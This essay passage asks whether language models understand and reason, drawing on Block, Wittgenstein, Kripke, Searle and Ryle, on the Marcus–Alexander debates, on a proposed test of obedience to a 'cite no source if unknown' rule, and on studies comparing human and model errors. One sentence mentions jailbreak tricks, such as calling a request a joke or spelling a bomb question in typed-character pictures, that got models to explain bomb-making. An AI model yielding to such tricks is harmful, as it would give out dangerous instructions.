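The dispute over letter-string analogies is harder to resolve. In one such puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way, which gives MNQ. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models could match or beat the average person on several kinds of new analogy problem, including this one. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet. If the new order begins D, H, K, B, T, Q, M, A, then DHK changes to DHT, because T comes two places after K, and BTQ should change to BTA.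 The models did worse on these puzzles, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzle also requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, and models of the time counted badly unless they could run code. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to keep count, but this may be easier for them, especially when they can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

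This defence is weaker than Lampinen's, because counting may not be incidental to the task. A model may have learned from its training text that E comes two places after C, and that familiarity with the alphabet, rather than any grasp of analogy, could explain its earlier success. Millière and Rathkopf would treat the demand to count as auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role in its normal successes. This criterion is sound, but applying it requires knowing what the parts do. An easier test is to let the model count with code. If Webb and colleagues are right, this should close most of the gap in performance between the ordinary and the shuffled alphabet.

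Without such checks, a defender can blame any failure on some auxiliary factor, just as a critic can dismiss any success as imitation.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a machine that can converse sensibly for an hour but has no intelligence, a well-known counterexample to the idea that good enough behaviour proves intelligence. Programmers first list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. The list is finite because vocabulary and typing time are limited. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with it and types the second sentence. After the interrogator answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth.

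The machine has a sensible reply to anything an interrogator might type, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because programmers thought of every clever reply beforehand. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant play is no evidence that he is brilliant himself. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

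He accepts that intelligence could come from a process unlike the human one. He writes that if Martians behaved just as people do but had very different psychological mechanisms, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny their intelligence. He rules out only a very simple process working on an enormous memory. His machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs, though he admits that he cannot say much about what this richness is.

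Millière and Rathkopf's demand for generality does not by itself exclude Block's machine. They deny that a table of sums can add, because it cannot handle a sum it does not contain. But Block's table contains every case that can come up in an hour's conversation, so if generality means giving good answers across the whole range of inputs, his machine has it. To exclude the machine, one has to add that a general method gets many answers out of much less stored material, and that is a condition on the process. Block makes the same point about a proposal, based on the work of the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, that an intelligent system must avoid an explosive growth of search. He says that anyone who adds this to a test of behaviour has already granted that what happens inside the system matters.

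Not everyone accepts that the example works. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. But a defender of the comparison can accept Block's conclusion. A requirement that a system work out its answers from limited material does not refer to brains or people, and ordinary testing can provide substantial evidence that a system meets it.

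The reason is the size of the table. Block considers a rough estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words. With a hundred such sentences in an hour, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a definition of intelligence. But physical possibility matters a good deal when we judge actual machines. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber examined whether such a machine is physically possible, using the limits on how much information a region of space can hold and how fast signals can cross it. He reports in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that a memorising machine could pass a test lasting a few seconds at most. So a language model that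 talks sensibly for an hour, whatever the interrogator brings up, cannot be looking up whole conversations.

A language model may still look up particular facts, and recalling a reference is closer to looking something up than to adding numbers, because nobody can derive an article's page numbers from general principles. A library catalogue is a plain table with no more intelligence than Block's machine, yet its behaviour conforms to the citation rule, since a search for a title it does not hold returns no record. Readers can hold a language model to the same rule without implying that it reasons.

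### Alexander and Marcus on what a failure shows

Block's example is a warning against reading too much into good answers. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander and Gary Marcus argued publicly about what a model's bad answers show. Marcus, partly with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, had published lists of simple problems that OpenAI's models got wrong. GPT-2 gave a total of five trophies for a prompt in which two were on a table and another was added. Given a story about someone who drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker was dead. Marcus took these failures as evidence that the models had no real grasp of the world and that the field should consider a different approach.

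Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, gave a newer version of GPT-3 prompts that earlier models had failed. It got five to seven of the nine GPT-2 failures right, depending on how strictly they were marked, and he scored it 4.5 out of 6 on the original GPT-3's failures. He described a cycle in which a critic finds a trivial task that a model fails and says that the task requires true intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then does the task, and the critic finds a slightly harder one. Alexander allowed that models might still lack something that people have, but he thought these failures were not evidence of that, since larger models kept getting the same tasks right.

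Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but said the particular questions had never been the point. He said new failures of physical, social and practical reasoning were still easy to find, as he would expect of systems that match longer and longer sequences of words without a model of the world. Davis also noticed that Alexander had tested only prompts that the older models got wrong, so his test could not have revealed any on which the newer model had got worse.

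Alexander answered that people make such mistakes too. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. He also cited the psychologist Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that bears are white wherever there is always snow and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there were. The man said he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. Alexander suggested that logical reasoning in people also grows out of pattern-matching and needs age, schooling and concentration to work well.

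One child's score on a short list of questions is weak evidence that children and GPT-3 answer them in the same way. But it does count against inferring a total lack of understanding from a silly answer, because nobody infers that about the child.

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus said that he had offered evidence and never claimed proof. He also thought that Alexander had set the wrong target. Humans are bad at arithmetic, but he argued that a machine's mistakes in arithmetic are no reason to call it a general intelligence. He added in a footnote that particular kinds of error might show whether a system is a good model of human thinking, a question he had studied for his doctorate.

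Alexander had meanwhile made a bet with a commenter called Vitor. Image generators of the time muddled complex prompts, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut when the prompt asked for it on a fox. Vitor thought this happened because they lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem might take human-level AI. They settled on five prompts, one of which asked for a library scene in stained glass, where a raven holding a key in its beak perches on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win $100 if, by June 2025, the best system got every detail right on three of the five, with ten attempts at each.

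Alexander claimed victory after three months, but withdrew the claim when professional raters accepted the pictures for only one of the five prompts. In January 2024 they accepted two. In mid-2025 GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, produced correct pictures for all five, and the bet's judge declared Alexander the winner. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander (2025) drew a much larger conclusion, that "real understanding" is just what people call matching patterns as deep as those humans can match.

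Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won the bet, but not that AI had mastered compositionality, roughly the ability to understand or build a whole in terms of its parts. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. The bet's five prompts had also been public for three years, so they might have been in the training data. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 390* that GPT-4o succeeds on other prompts of about the same difficulty. Marcus predicted that failures like these would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

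The outcome is strong evidence against Vitor's diagnosis, since models that were not close to human-level AI produced pictures that supposedly required it. It is much weaker evidence for Alexander's theory of understanding, because the bet was about pictures rather than text, and five successes, or even fifty, are compatible with several accounts of what happens inside a model. Marcus's counterexamples come from a single 2025 model and show that its ability was limited, not absent.

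In mathematics, critics can no longer point to poor results. In 2026 models produced proofs of open problems, and computers checked every step. Nobody could have stored these proofs in advance, as Block's programmers did with every clever reply, because nobody had found them yet. Anyone who still holds that models do not reason therefore has to argue from the process. They can reasonably point out that a proof checker rejects false steps, so a system can make many bad attempts before a good one, and they may call this search rather than insight. The checker is also a reason not to expect the same reliability with references, because no comparable check removes false ones when a model cites from its parameters alone.

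### Which charge survives

These arguments are strongest against the strict charge that mental words do not apply to models at all. Block gives that charge its best support, because his machine suggests that some processes rule out intelligence however good the behaviour is. But he rules out only one kind of process, and people have to examine a model to learn whether it works that way. If it does, "the model reasoned" is false in the same way that "he worked out those brilliant moves" is false of the man who copied the grandmasters. The claim about him is an ordinary mistake rather than a category error, because he is a person and can reason.

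The explanatory charge holds up better. A model may meet a human standard by steps no person would take, so its success does not justify explaining its answers by human steps. Millière and Rathkopf themselves warn that researchers who look inside a model may project human strategies onto what they find. Explanations such as "it forgot the paper" require evidence from the model, as do explanations such as "it looked the sum up in a table".

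The reply does not answer the predictive charge and even gives it some support, because two methods that agree on familiar cases can fail on different ones. A table of sums, for example, fails at the first sum it lacks, which an algorithm for addition can still compute. Experiments that measure this divergence need matched conditions, as Lampinen's had.

The difference in process also limits what critics who stress it can infer from a model's mistakes. If an illustrator kept drawing two heads on a bear that was supposed to have three, a client would suspect that he had not understood the request, because the client knows roughly how people draw and where they slip. That knowledge may not apply to a model, which could make the same mistake for a quite different reason. Marcus observes that one output rarely reveals much, since different mechanisms can produce the same answer. He was discounting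 successes, but different mechanisms can produce the same failure too. A critic cannot reject the comparison with people and then infer that a model understands nothing because no person would have made its mistake. Likewise, anyone who thinks a model works too differently from people to have noticed that a source was missing needs more evidence than the fabricated citation to show that nothing inside the model registered the gap.

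## The reply that obeying the citation rule shows understanding

Defenders of the comparison can also argue that if a model sometimes obeys the instruction "cite no source if unknown", it understands the rule. On this view, people can fairly say that the model should have known better when it does invent a paper.

Obeying the rule takes several steps. The model has to treat the instruction as a conditional, not as an order to stop citing altogether. It has to retain the instruction until a citation is due, which may be many paragraphs later. It then has to judge whether it has a suitable source. If it doesn't, it must leave out a reference that would have fitted the sentence and tell the user that it has no source, because the user might otherwise assume that the claim needs no reference.

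### Why obedience looks like understanding

Many instructions are much easier to obey than the citation rule. A one-line script could enforce "never use the word *crucial*" by deleting the word. A script like that couldn't enforce the citation rule, because a surname and a year look the same on the page whether or not the model knows the paper. The rule depends on the model's own state, so given the same request, a model that has retained the paper should cite it and one that hasn't should abstain.

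A model may need to cite a source almost anywhere, such as in an essay on Roman drains, a footnote to a legal memo, or a reply to a user who types "says who?", so no fixed phrase triggers the rule. The model also can't have copied the right response to each case from its pretraining text, because the people who wrote that text couldn't know what that model would retain. Developers can add examples in post-training, but only for a small sample of the possible cases. A model that still gets most new cases right must be using the content of the rule in some form. People would say that a new librarian understood the same instruction if she brought back the right book when she could and otherwise came back with nothing.

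*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, explains why people draw this kind of inference. It argues that the concept of understanding helps people quickly identify who will cope when circumstances change, an ability it calls robust competence. But it adds that understanding, in the sense of having a mental model of how a domain is structured, is only one of several possible grounds for such competence. So a defender who argues from reliable obedience to understanding still has to rule out the other grounds.

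### Conforming to a rule and following it

Behaviour conforms to a rule if it matches what the rule requires, and follows the rule if the rule guides it. A motorist stuck behind a tractor conforms to the speed limit even if she doesn't know what it is.

The modern discussion of this difference starts with Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who trains a pupil to continue number series when given orders such as "+2", and tests him on numbers up to 1000. The pupil then continues past 1000 with 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he thought this was what she wanted. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because they fit his version of the order as well as hers. Wittgenstein compares the pupil to someone who naturally reacts to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist.

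The philosopher Saul Kripke turned this into a general argument in 1982, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out in detail. Suppose a woman has never dealt with numbers as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

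If she meant quus by "plus", she should have answered 5. Every sum she has done fits quus as well as it fits plus. She may reply that she learned a general instruction rather than a list of sums, but the sceptic can give a deviant reading of the instruction's words too. She may say that she is disposed to give the ordinary answer. But nobody is disposed to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers.

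People are also disposed to make mistakes. The encyclopedia describes Smith, who answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19 because she systematically fails to carry. If her dispositions determine what she means by "+", she has made no mistake and has correctly computed a different function.

The same puzzle can arise with the citation rule. Suppose a model abstains properly when a user asks for one paper but invents papers when a user asks for fifteen. It may be breaking the citation rule in the long lists, or it may be following a different rule that makes an exception for them. A researcher who asked only for single papers could not tell which rule the model was following.

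*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models. It argues that a model based solely on finite past uses cannot capture what a word means, because finite past use never determines whether someone means plus or quus. But Kripke's sceptic allows a person perfect access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour, and still finds nothing that determines which she means, so the argument applies to people as well. Kripke called its conclusion, that nobody means anything by any word, "insane and intolerable", and looked for a way to accept the sceptic's premises without accepting that conclusion.

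His solution was to stop searching for a fact inside the speaker and look at when a community is prepared to say that someone means addition. It says so when her answers agree with everyone else's often enough, especially on simple sums, and her wrong answers are not bizarre. *The Paradox in PU § 201* notes critics' complaint that Kripke considered only the first part of the passage he relied on. Wittgenstein begins section 201 of his book with the paradox that any action can be made to accord with a rule, but then calls this a misunderstanding. He says there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that people show it in what they call following the rule and going against it from case to case. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) connects this way of grasping a rule with custom, training and agreement.

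On either reading, following a rule is connected to a shared practice. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses this connection to argue that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because a rule-follower belongs to a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what she does. The paper holds that understanding is a status people have within such a practice, and that treating it as an internal property of a system is a category mistake in Ryle's sense.

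This argument also weakens the critics' case, because if understanding isn't an internal property, nobody can deny it to a model by describing how it predicts tokens. Whether a model understands then depends largely on what taking part in a practice involves. People already evaluate and correct the references that models produce, and graders do so systematically during post-training. But a pupil eventually answers for her own work and holds other people to the rule, and it is much less clear that a model does this in the sense meant in *Asymmetric Communication*.

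### Quine on rules that guide

W. V. Quine drew a plainer distinction that is easier to test. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagines two English grammars that generate exactly the same sentences. Danish boys at one school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Quine explains that a rule fits behaviour if it truly describes it, and guides behaviour if it helps cause it. Even a falling stone obeys the law of falling bodies in the first sense. He adds that a rule guides someone only if that person "knows the rule and can state it".

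A model can easily state the citation rule, because the rule is in its prompt. A researcher can check whether the rule has any effect by removing it. Post-training already leads many models to abstain some of the time, so a model may abstain just as often without the rule. In that case its behaviour fits the rule, but the rule isn't guiding it. If adding the rule makes the model stop citing sources it doesn't know, while it still cites those it does, the rule is guiding its behaviour.

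Quine was arguing with Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers are guided by rules of grammar they cannot state. Quine asked what evidence could show that speakers unconsciously follow one of two equivalent grammars rather than the other, and thought it would have to lie in their observable dispositions. King writes in *Quine and Chomsky* that most people think Chomsky answered Quine adequately, but King disagrees. Researchers can look for unstated guidance in language models more directly, using a method Quine did not consider. They can alter a model's internal features and see whether its output changes, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California.

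### Searle's Chinese room

Some philosophers think that guidance of this kind, however extensive, would never be enough for understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980), who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for which symbols to hand back in response to which others. He identifies the symbols entirely by shape. The people outside call the symbols they send in "questions" and the ones he returns "answers", and they cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's. Yet he understands none of the Chinese. A computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

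Suppose someone sends the citation rule into the room in Chinese, followed by a request for a paper on river dredging. Searle works through his instructions and hands back symbols that mean "I know of no such paper." The room has obeyed the rule, but Searle doesn't know that he has received a rule. He does understand the English rules he follows, but those are about the shapes of symbols, not about sources.

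The most common answer is the systems reply. Its proponents concede that Searle does not understand Chinese, but argue that he is only one part of a system, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that if he memorised everything and did the work in his head, he would be the entire system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

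The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a variant called the virtual mind reply. If people outside ask in Chinese how tall the speaker is or what it had for breakfast, the answers will not be Searle's. So if the running program creates something that understands Chinese, that something isn't Searle, and his ignorance of Chinese is no evidence against its existence. The entry also reports that Margaret Boden accused Searle of a category mistake, comparable to saying that the brain is intelligent when it only causes a person's intelligence.

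The citation rule fits these two replies. Even if Searle has read a good paper on river dredging, the room will answer that it knows of none, because its answer depends on the program and the stored symbols. Since the rule concerns the system's ignorance rather than Searle's, the system is the natural candidate for whatever understanding there is.

Others accept that the room understands nothing but think that a computer in a robot body, with cameras and wheels, could learn as a child does what words refer to. Another reply is that people also judge one another's understanding by behaviour, so anyone who refuses to judge the room that way should also doubt that other people understand. Still others distrust intuitions about such a strange case.

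None of these replies proves that the room understands, and Searle has a point that the systems reply merely insists it does. But his story shows at most that correct behaviour does not guarantee understanding. It also applies to every program, however well it performs, so if Searle is right, a model that never broke the citation rule would understand it no better than one that broke it every day. A critic who treats models' fabricated citations as evidence that they don't understand must therefore be relying on some other argument.

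### Ryle's clock and circus seal

Ryle drew the line differently, holding that an intelligent agent must apply criteria and not just satisfy them. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, yet nobody calls either intelligent. A library catalogue, like the clock, satisfies criteria without applying them.

Ryle argued that applying a criterion cannot mean consulting it inwardly before acting. Consulting a rule is itself something one can do sensibly or stupidly, since a man about to rescue a swimmer might call to mind a cooking recipe. If every intelligent act needed an intelligent consultation first, that consultation would need another before it, and nobody could ever start. He concluded that sensible and silly acts differ in "not their parentage but their procedure". This regress is his main argument for tying intelligence to how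 someone performs rather than to hidden steps that come first.

Ryle describes a boy learning chess who begins by reciting the rules to himself. Later the boy simply makes the permitted moves, avoids the forbidden ones and protests when his opponent breaks a rule. By then he may have forgotten how to state the rules, but Ryle says he still knows them. By Quine's definition, they no longer guide him. Ryle's view fits ordinary talk better here. It also implies that a person or model that can recite the rules accurately but cannot make the moves does not know how to play.

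To tell skill from luck, Ryle looked at several kinds of evidence, because no single sign is decisive but a modest collection usually is. When a soldier hits the bull's-eye, an observer considers his later shots, whether he can still hit it when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and what advice he gives his neighbour. When a drunkard makes a brilliant move at chess, the spectators put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules and he can't explain why he made this one.

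A critic might answer that the credit for a seal's tricks belongs to its trainer, and that post-training just drills a model. But Ryle himself distinguishes drill, which produces replicas of earlier performances, from training, which produces someone who can deal with new situations and improve on earlier performances. A model that abstains correctly in situations its developers never rehearsed is therefore doing more than the seal. It falls short on improvement, because its parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. It can use a correction later in the same conversation, but it won't carry that correction into the next one without some added form of memory.

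### A model that never cites

A model can follow the citation rule without any judgement by never citing anything. Suppose researchers ask two models 200 questions each, and each model can correctly name a suitable source for 100 of them but not for the other 100. Model A never cites a source. Model B gives no citation for 90 of the questions where it can't name a suitable source, and for 15 of those where it can.

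A researcher who counts only breaches will prefer A, which never cites an unknown source, to B, which does so ten times. But A would have produced exactly the same record if its instruction had been "never cite". To get round this problem, one can measure discrimination, which is how much more often a model withholds a source when it does not know one than when it does:

discrimination = share of unknown sources withheld − share of known sources withheld

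For A this is 1.00 − 1.00 = 0. For B it is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. Two other simple policies in the table also score zero.

| Model | Silent on 100 unknown sources | Silent on 100 known sources | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which never cites | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 15 | 0.75 |
| One that always cites | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One that abstains at random half the time | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Only B's record is evidence about whether the model understands the rule. A might understand the rule and be extremely cautious, or it might not understand the rule at all, and its silence is equally compatible with both. Chance cannot easily explain B's result, because with 100 questions of each kind the margin of error is only about 0.09 either way.

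The test depends on deciding fairly which sources a model can already cite correctly. Before introducing the rule, a researcher could ask the model for each paper's reference several times, and count the paper as one it can cite if the reference is usually right.

A high score also does not mean that readers can trust the references. In the test, B gives 85 references to known sources and 10 to unknown ones. If the first group is all correct and the second all false, about one reference in ten is false. But in an obscure field, only 100 questions in 1,000 might have known sources. At the same rates, B would give 85 correct references and 90 false ones, so more than half would be false even though its discrimination would still be 0.75.

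### Marcus's mirror argument

Marcus, by contrast, treats disobedience as evidence that models lack understanding. About two years ago he told Leah Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path* that nobody can give a model an instruction such as "don't hallucinate" and expect it to comply reliably. He blamed this on a failure to grasp abstract meaning. Philosophers distinguish the extension of "even number", which is the list of all even numbers, from its abstract meaning, which determines what belongs on the list. Marcus thinks neural networks work with the list and never grasp the meaning.

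He supported this with an experiment from 1998, in which he trained small networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks returned some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so the training examples also fit the rule "copy all the digits except the last, then write 0". These networks are a real counterpart to the pupil who goes wrong after 1000. A different rule would explain the pattern of their failures, so Marcus could reasonably conclude that they had not learned to copy numbers.

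Scattered failures to obey "don't hallucinate" are much weaker evidence. A model may break the citation rule because it never grasped the conditional, but also because it lost track of the instruction in a long conversation, misjudged what it knows, or failed to suppress a fluent reference. Marcus himself says models cannot obey "don't use copyrighted materials" because they are trained on such materials and won't be able to judge, which is a failure to detect when the rule applies. A waiter can understand that he must not serve nuts to anyone with an allergy and still do it because nobody told him who has one.

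Marcus himself gives another example in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*. A model wrote that he owned a pet chicken called Henrietta. He suspects that it had confused him with Gary Oswalt, an illustrator who worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. If so, the model recombined things it had read, and the mistake is no evidence about whether it understands what "true" or "unknown" means.

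A second piece of evidence is less damaging than it first looks. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* describes tests by Apple researchers on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The models did no better when the researchers gave them an algorithm that solves the puzzle, so that they only had to carry out the steps. But a tower of ten discs takes at least 1,023 moves, and a person who understood the procedure could easily lose her place. A mistake on the fifth move would suggest misunderstanding far more strongly than a mistake on the five-hundredth. The tests also used models from 2025 or earlier, and the long computer-checked proofs of 2026 make it hard to believe that current models can't carry out formal steps.

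People often break rules that they understand. Ryle remarks that we can plan shrewdly and then break our own rules in practice. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who guess at hard exam questions. A student may understand "leave the answer blank if you don't know" and guess anyway, because blanks get no marks. Scoring that rewards guessing could likewise lead a model to break the citation rule even if it understands it.

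This point means that breaking the rule doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, but it doesn't show that the model has it either. People think a speeding driver understands the limit because he slows down when he sees a camera, and they need comparable evidence about a model. The point also doesn't make the model more reliable, which matters more than understanding to someone who needs a correct bibliography.

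### Evidence that would count

Discrimination is the best place to start, provided the model isn't relying on an easier cue. For example, it could score well on a careless test by abstaining whenever a topic sounds obscure and citing whenever it sounds familiar. Researchers can prevent this by pairing equally obscure papers, one that the model can reproduce and one that it can't. They should also run the test with and without the rule to find out how much of the discrimination is due to the instruction. Separate experiments would be needed to test whether models have an internal signal of ignorance to draw on.

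If a model understands the rule, it should also be able to tell known sources from doubtful ones when the wording or format changes. It should treat "list nothing you couldn't vouch for" much as it treats "cite no source if unknown", and should apply either rule to footnotes, spreadsheets and references in another language. A harder test is to change what the rule requires. If a user says "give doubtful sources too, but mark them with a question mark", the model should mark the sources it would previously have left out. No finite set of tests will exclude every quus-like alternative, but the same is true of tests on children. In practice, it is most important to test for exceptions that a model is likely to have learned, such as an exception for long lists.

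Explaining the rule is weaker evidence, because models explain well. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but after doing so they often failed to classify examples, produce new ones or edit them correctly. GPT-4o, for example, explained a concept properly and then misused it. People do this less often, or at least teachers assume so when they accept a good definition as a sign that a pupil has understood. Ryle describes a skater who says the ice will bear his weight but shows his doubts by keeping to the edge of the pond and calling his children away from the middle. So a researcher should ask a model to apply the rule to awkward cases, such as a paper whose title it can recall but whose authors it can't, and then check whether it treats such cases that way in its own answers.

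The chess player who protests at an illegal move suggests a test of self-correction. A researcher can give a model its own earlier reference list and ask which entries break the rule. This test also faces the blanket-silence problem, because many models back down whenever a user sounds doubtful. If a model withdraws 80 of 100 invented references when someone asks "are you sure?", but also withdraws 75 of 100 real ones, it is mostly giving way to the user. If it withdraws only 5 of the real ones, it is telling the two kinds apart. A model that strikes out an invented reference before anyone questions it would be better still, since Ryle's mark of a careful performer is a readiness to detect and correct his own lapses.

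## Whether people and models make the same mistakes

If a model's process differs from human thought in a way that matters, the model should make different kinds of errors, not just more or fewer of them. It might fail at things people find easy, or give wrong answers that no person would give. People who make the predictive charge expect this, since they think experience with people is a bad guide to what a model will get wrong.

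In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe human errors as fairly easy to anticipate. They come at the edge of what someone knows, and they cluster, so a person who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. People also tend to show their ignorance, and someone who is bad at calculus often answers "I don't know". A model's errors, by contrast, seem scattered evenly over all topics. It might be as likely to get a calculus problem wrong as to say that cabbages eat goats, and it sounds equally confident either way.

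Schneier and Sanders think some model errors resemble human ones. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, just as they alter people's answers to opinion polls. Some tricks for getting a model to break its rules, such as saying the request is only a joke, resemble tricks people play on each other. Other tricks would never fool a person. One group got models to explain how to build a bomb by spelling the dangerous part of the question in pictures made of typed characters.

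### Where the errors fall

The evidence suggests that model errors follow patterns rather than being scattered. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on questions that people were expected to answer reliably. The models averaged 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions but 83% on questions about images. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 garbled or invented references to little-cited papers far more often than to famous ones, which looks much like error at the limits of knowledge.

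Models' errors can also fall mostly on one side of politics. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, showed three models the homepages of 2,302 news outlets and compared their verdicts with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate outlets against fixed criteria. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the outlets it considers unreliable. Among the outlets it considers reliable, all three models called right-leaning ones unreliable much more often than centrist or left-leaning ones.

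But the mistakes may not cluster where a person would look for them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people did worst on the mathematical questions (76%) and best on the images (84%), while models did best on the mathematical questions and worst on the images. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, on a scale from 1 (people and models rank the categories identically by difficulty) to −1 (they rank them in opposite orders). The people and the models answered overlapping but different sets of questions, and the question writers were trying to make models fail, so the result is better evidence about the order of difficulty on this test than about questions in general.

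Schneier and Sanders were closer to the truth about confidence, at least for smaller models. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. In one task, respondents answer general-knowledge questions with two options and rate their confidence in each answer. The ratings are scored on how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.714 and the models scored 0.573. In another task, respondents place a high or low wager on each answer, and 37 of the 54 models chose the same wager every time.

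The models' stated confidence may not reflect all the information they have about whether their answers are right, because the probabilities they assigned to their answers separated right from wrong about as well as people's ratings did. Almost all of the models also answered without a reasoning trace, and none was a leading commercial model.

### The same wrong answers

To test whether people and models make the same mistakes, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 433 short problems about everyday causes to 46 models and, in smaller batches, to 142 people. In one problem, some soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the respondent has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder because it isn't on the stove, but people and models often choose "warmer".

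People got 71% of the problems right. The problems fell into 11 categories, each with one form asking for the outcome and another asking for the cause. Gemma-4-12b, a fairly small open model from Google, matched people best. Its performance across the 22 combinations correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. For instance, people and the model both did worse when the object north of Ali was a nearby painting than when it was a distant city, although turning round changes neither direction.

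The human errors were not just carelessness. When the researchers retested a second group later in the session on the questions they had got wrong, people tended to repeat their errors, and some wrote justifications for them. Small changes in content also had large effects. When there was coffee on the table, 79% of people correctly said it would get colder, but when there was stew, fewer than 1% did.

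Some of these answers may not be mistakes. Someone who mentions a stew and a stove is usually cooking the stew, and a reader might reasonably fill in the story that way. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the problems are somewhat ambiguous. If people and models fill in the same story, they are similar in how they interpret a text rather than in how badly they reason about heat.

The figure of 0.89 also needs some care because it belongs to the best match among 42 open models and compares averages over many questions. On a further set of problems that differed only in the object named, the correlation between gemma-4-12b and people was 0.40. But people also differ from one another, and within 15 of the 22 combinations, the model matched individual participants about as well as they matched each other.

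An earlier paper, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, used the Wason task, in which the respondent chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule. People found it hard, but did better when the rule described a realistic situation than when it was arbitrary. Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and a large version of PaLM 2, all now obsolete, also did better with realistic rules.

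Puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) reveal more about how someone went wrong than a choice between two options does, because the solver has to build an answer. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, Solim LeGris and colleagues tried to reconstruct the rules behind thousands of wrong grids. They started from a program that carries out the correct rule and had a language model propose edits to a few lines. They ran each edited program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong grid that a person or model had given, to within a cell or two.

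In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which becomes red. The most common wrong answer made the rightmost shape red instead, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

The method accounted for 49% of the human errors it was applied to, and 51% to 63% of the errors made by two open reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. Both people and models tended to use rules that were simpler than the correct one and fitted only some of the examples. The most common fault in both was picking the wrong feature, such as position instead of oddity.

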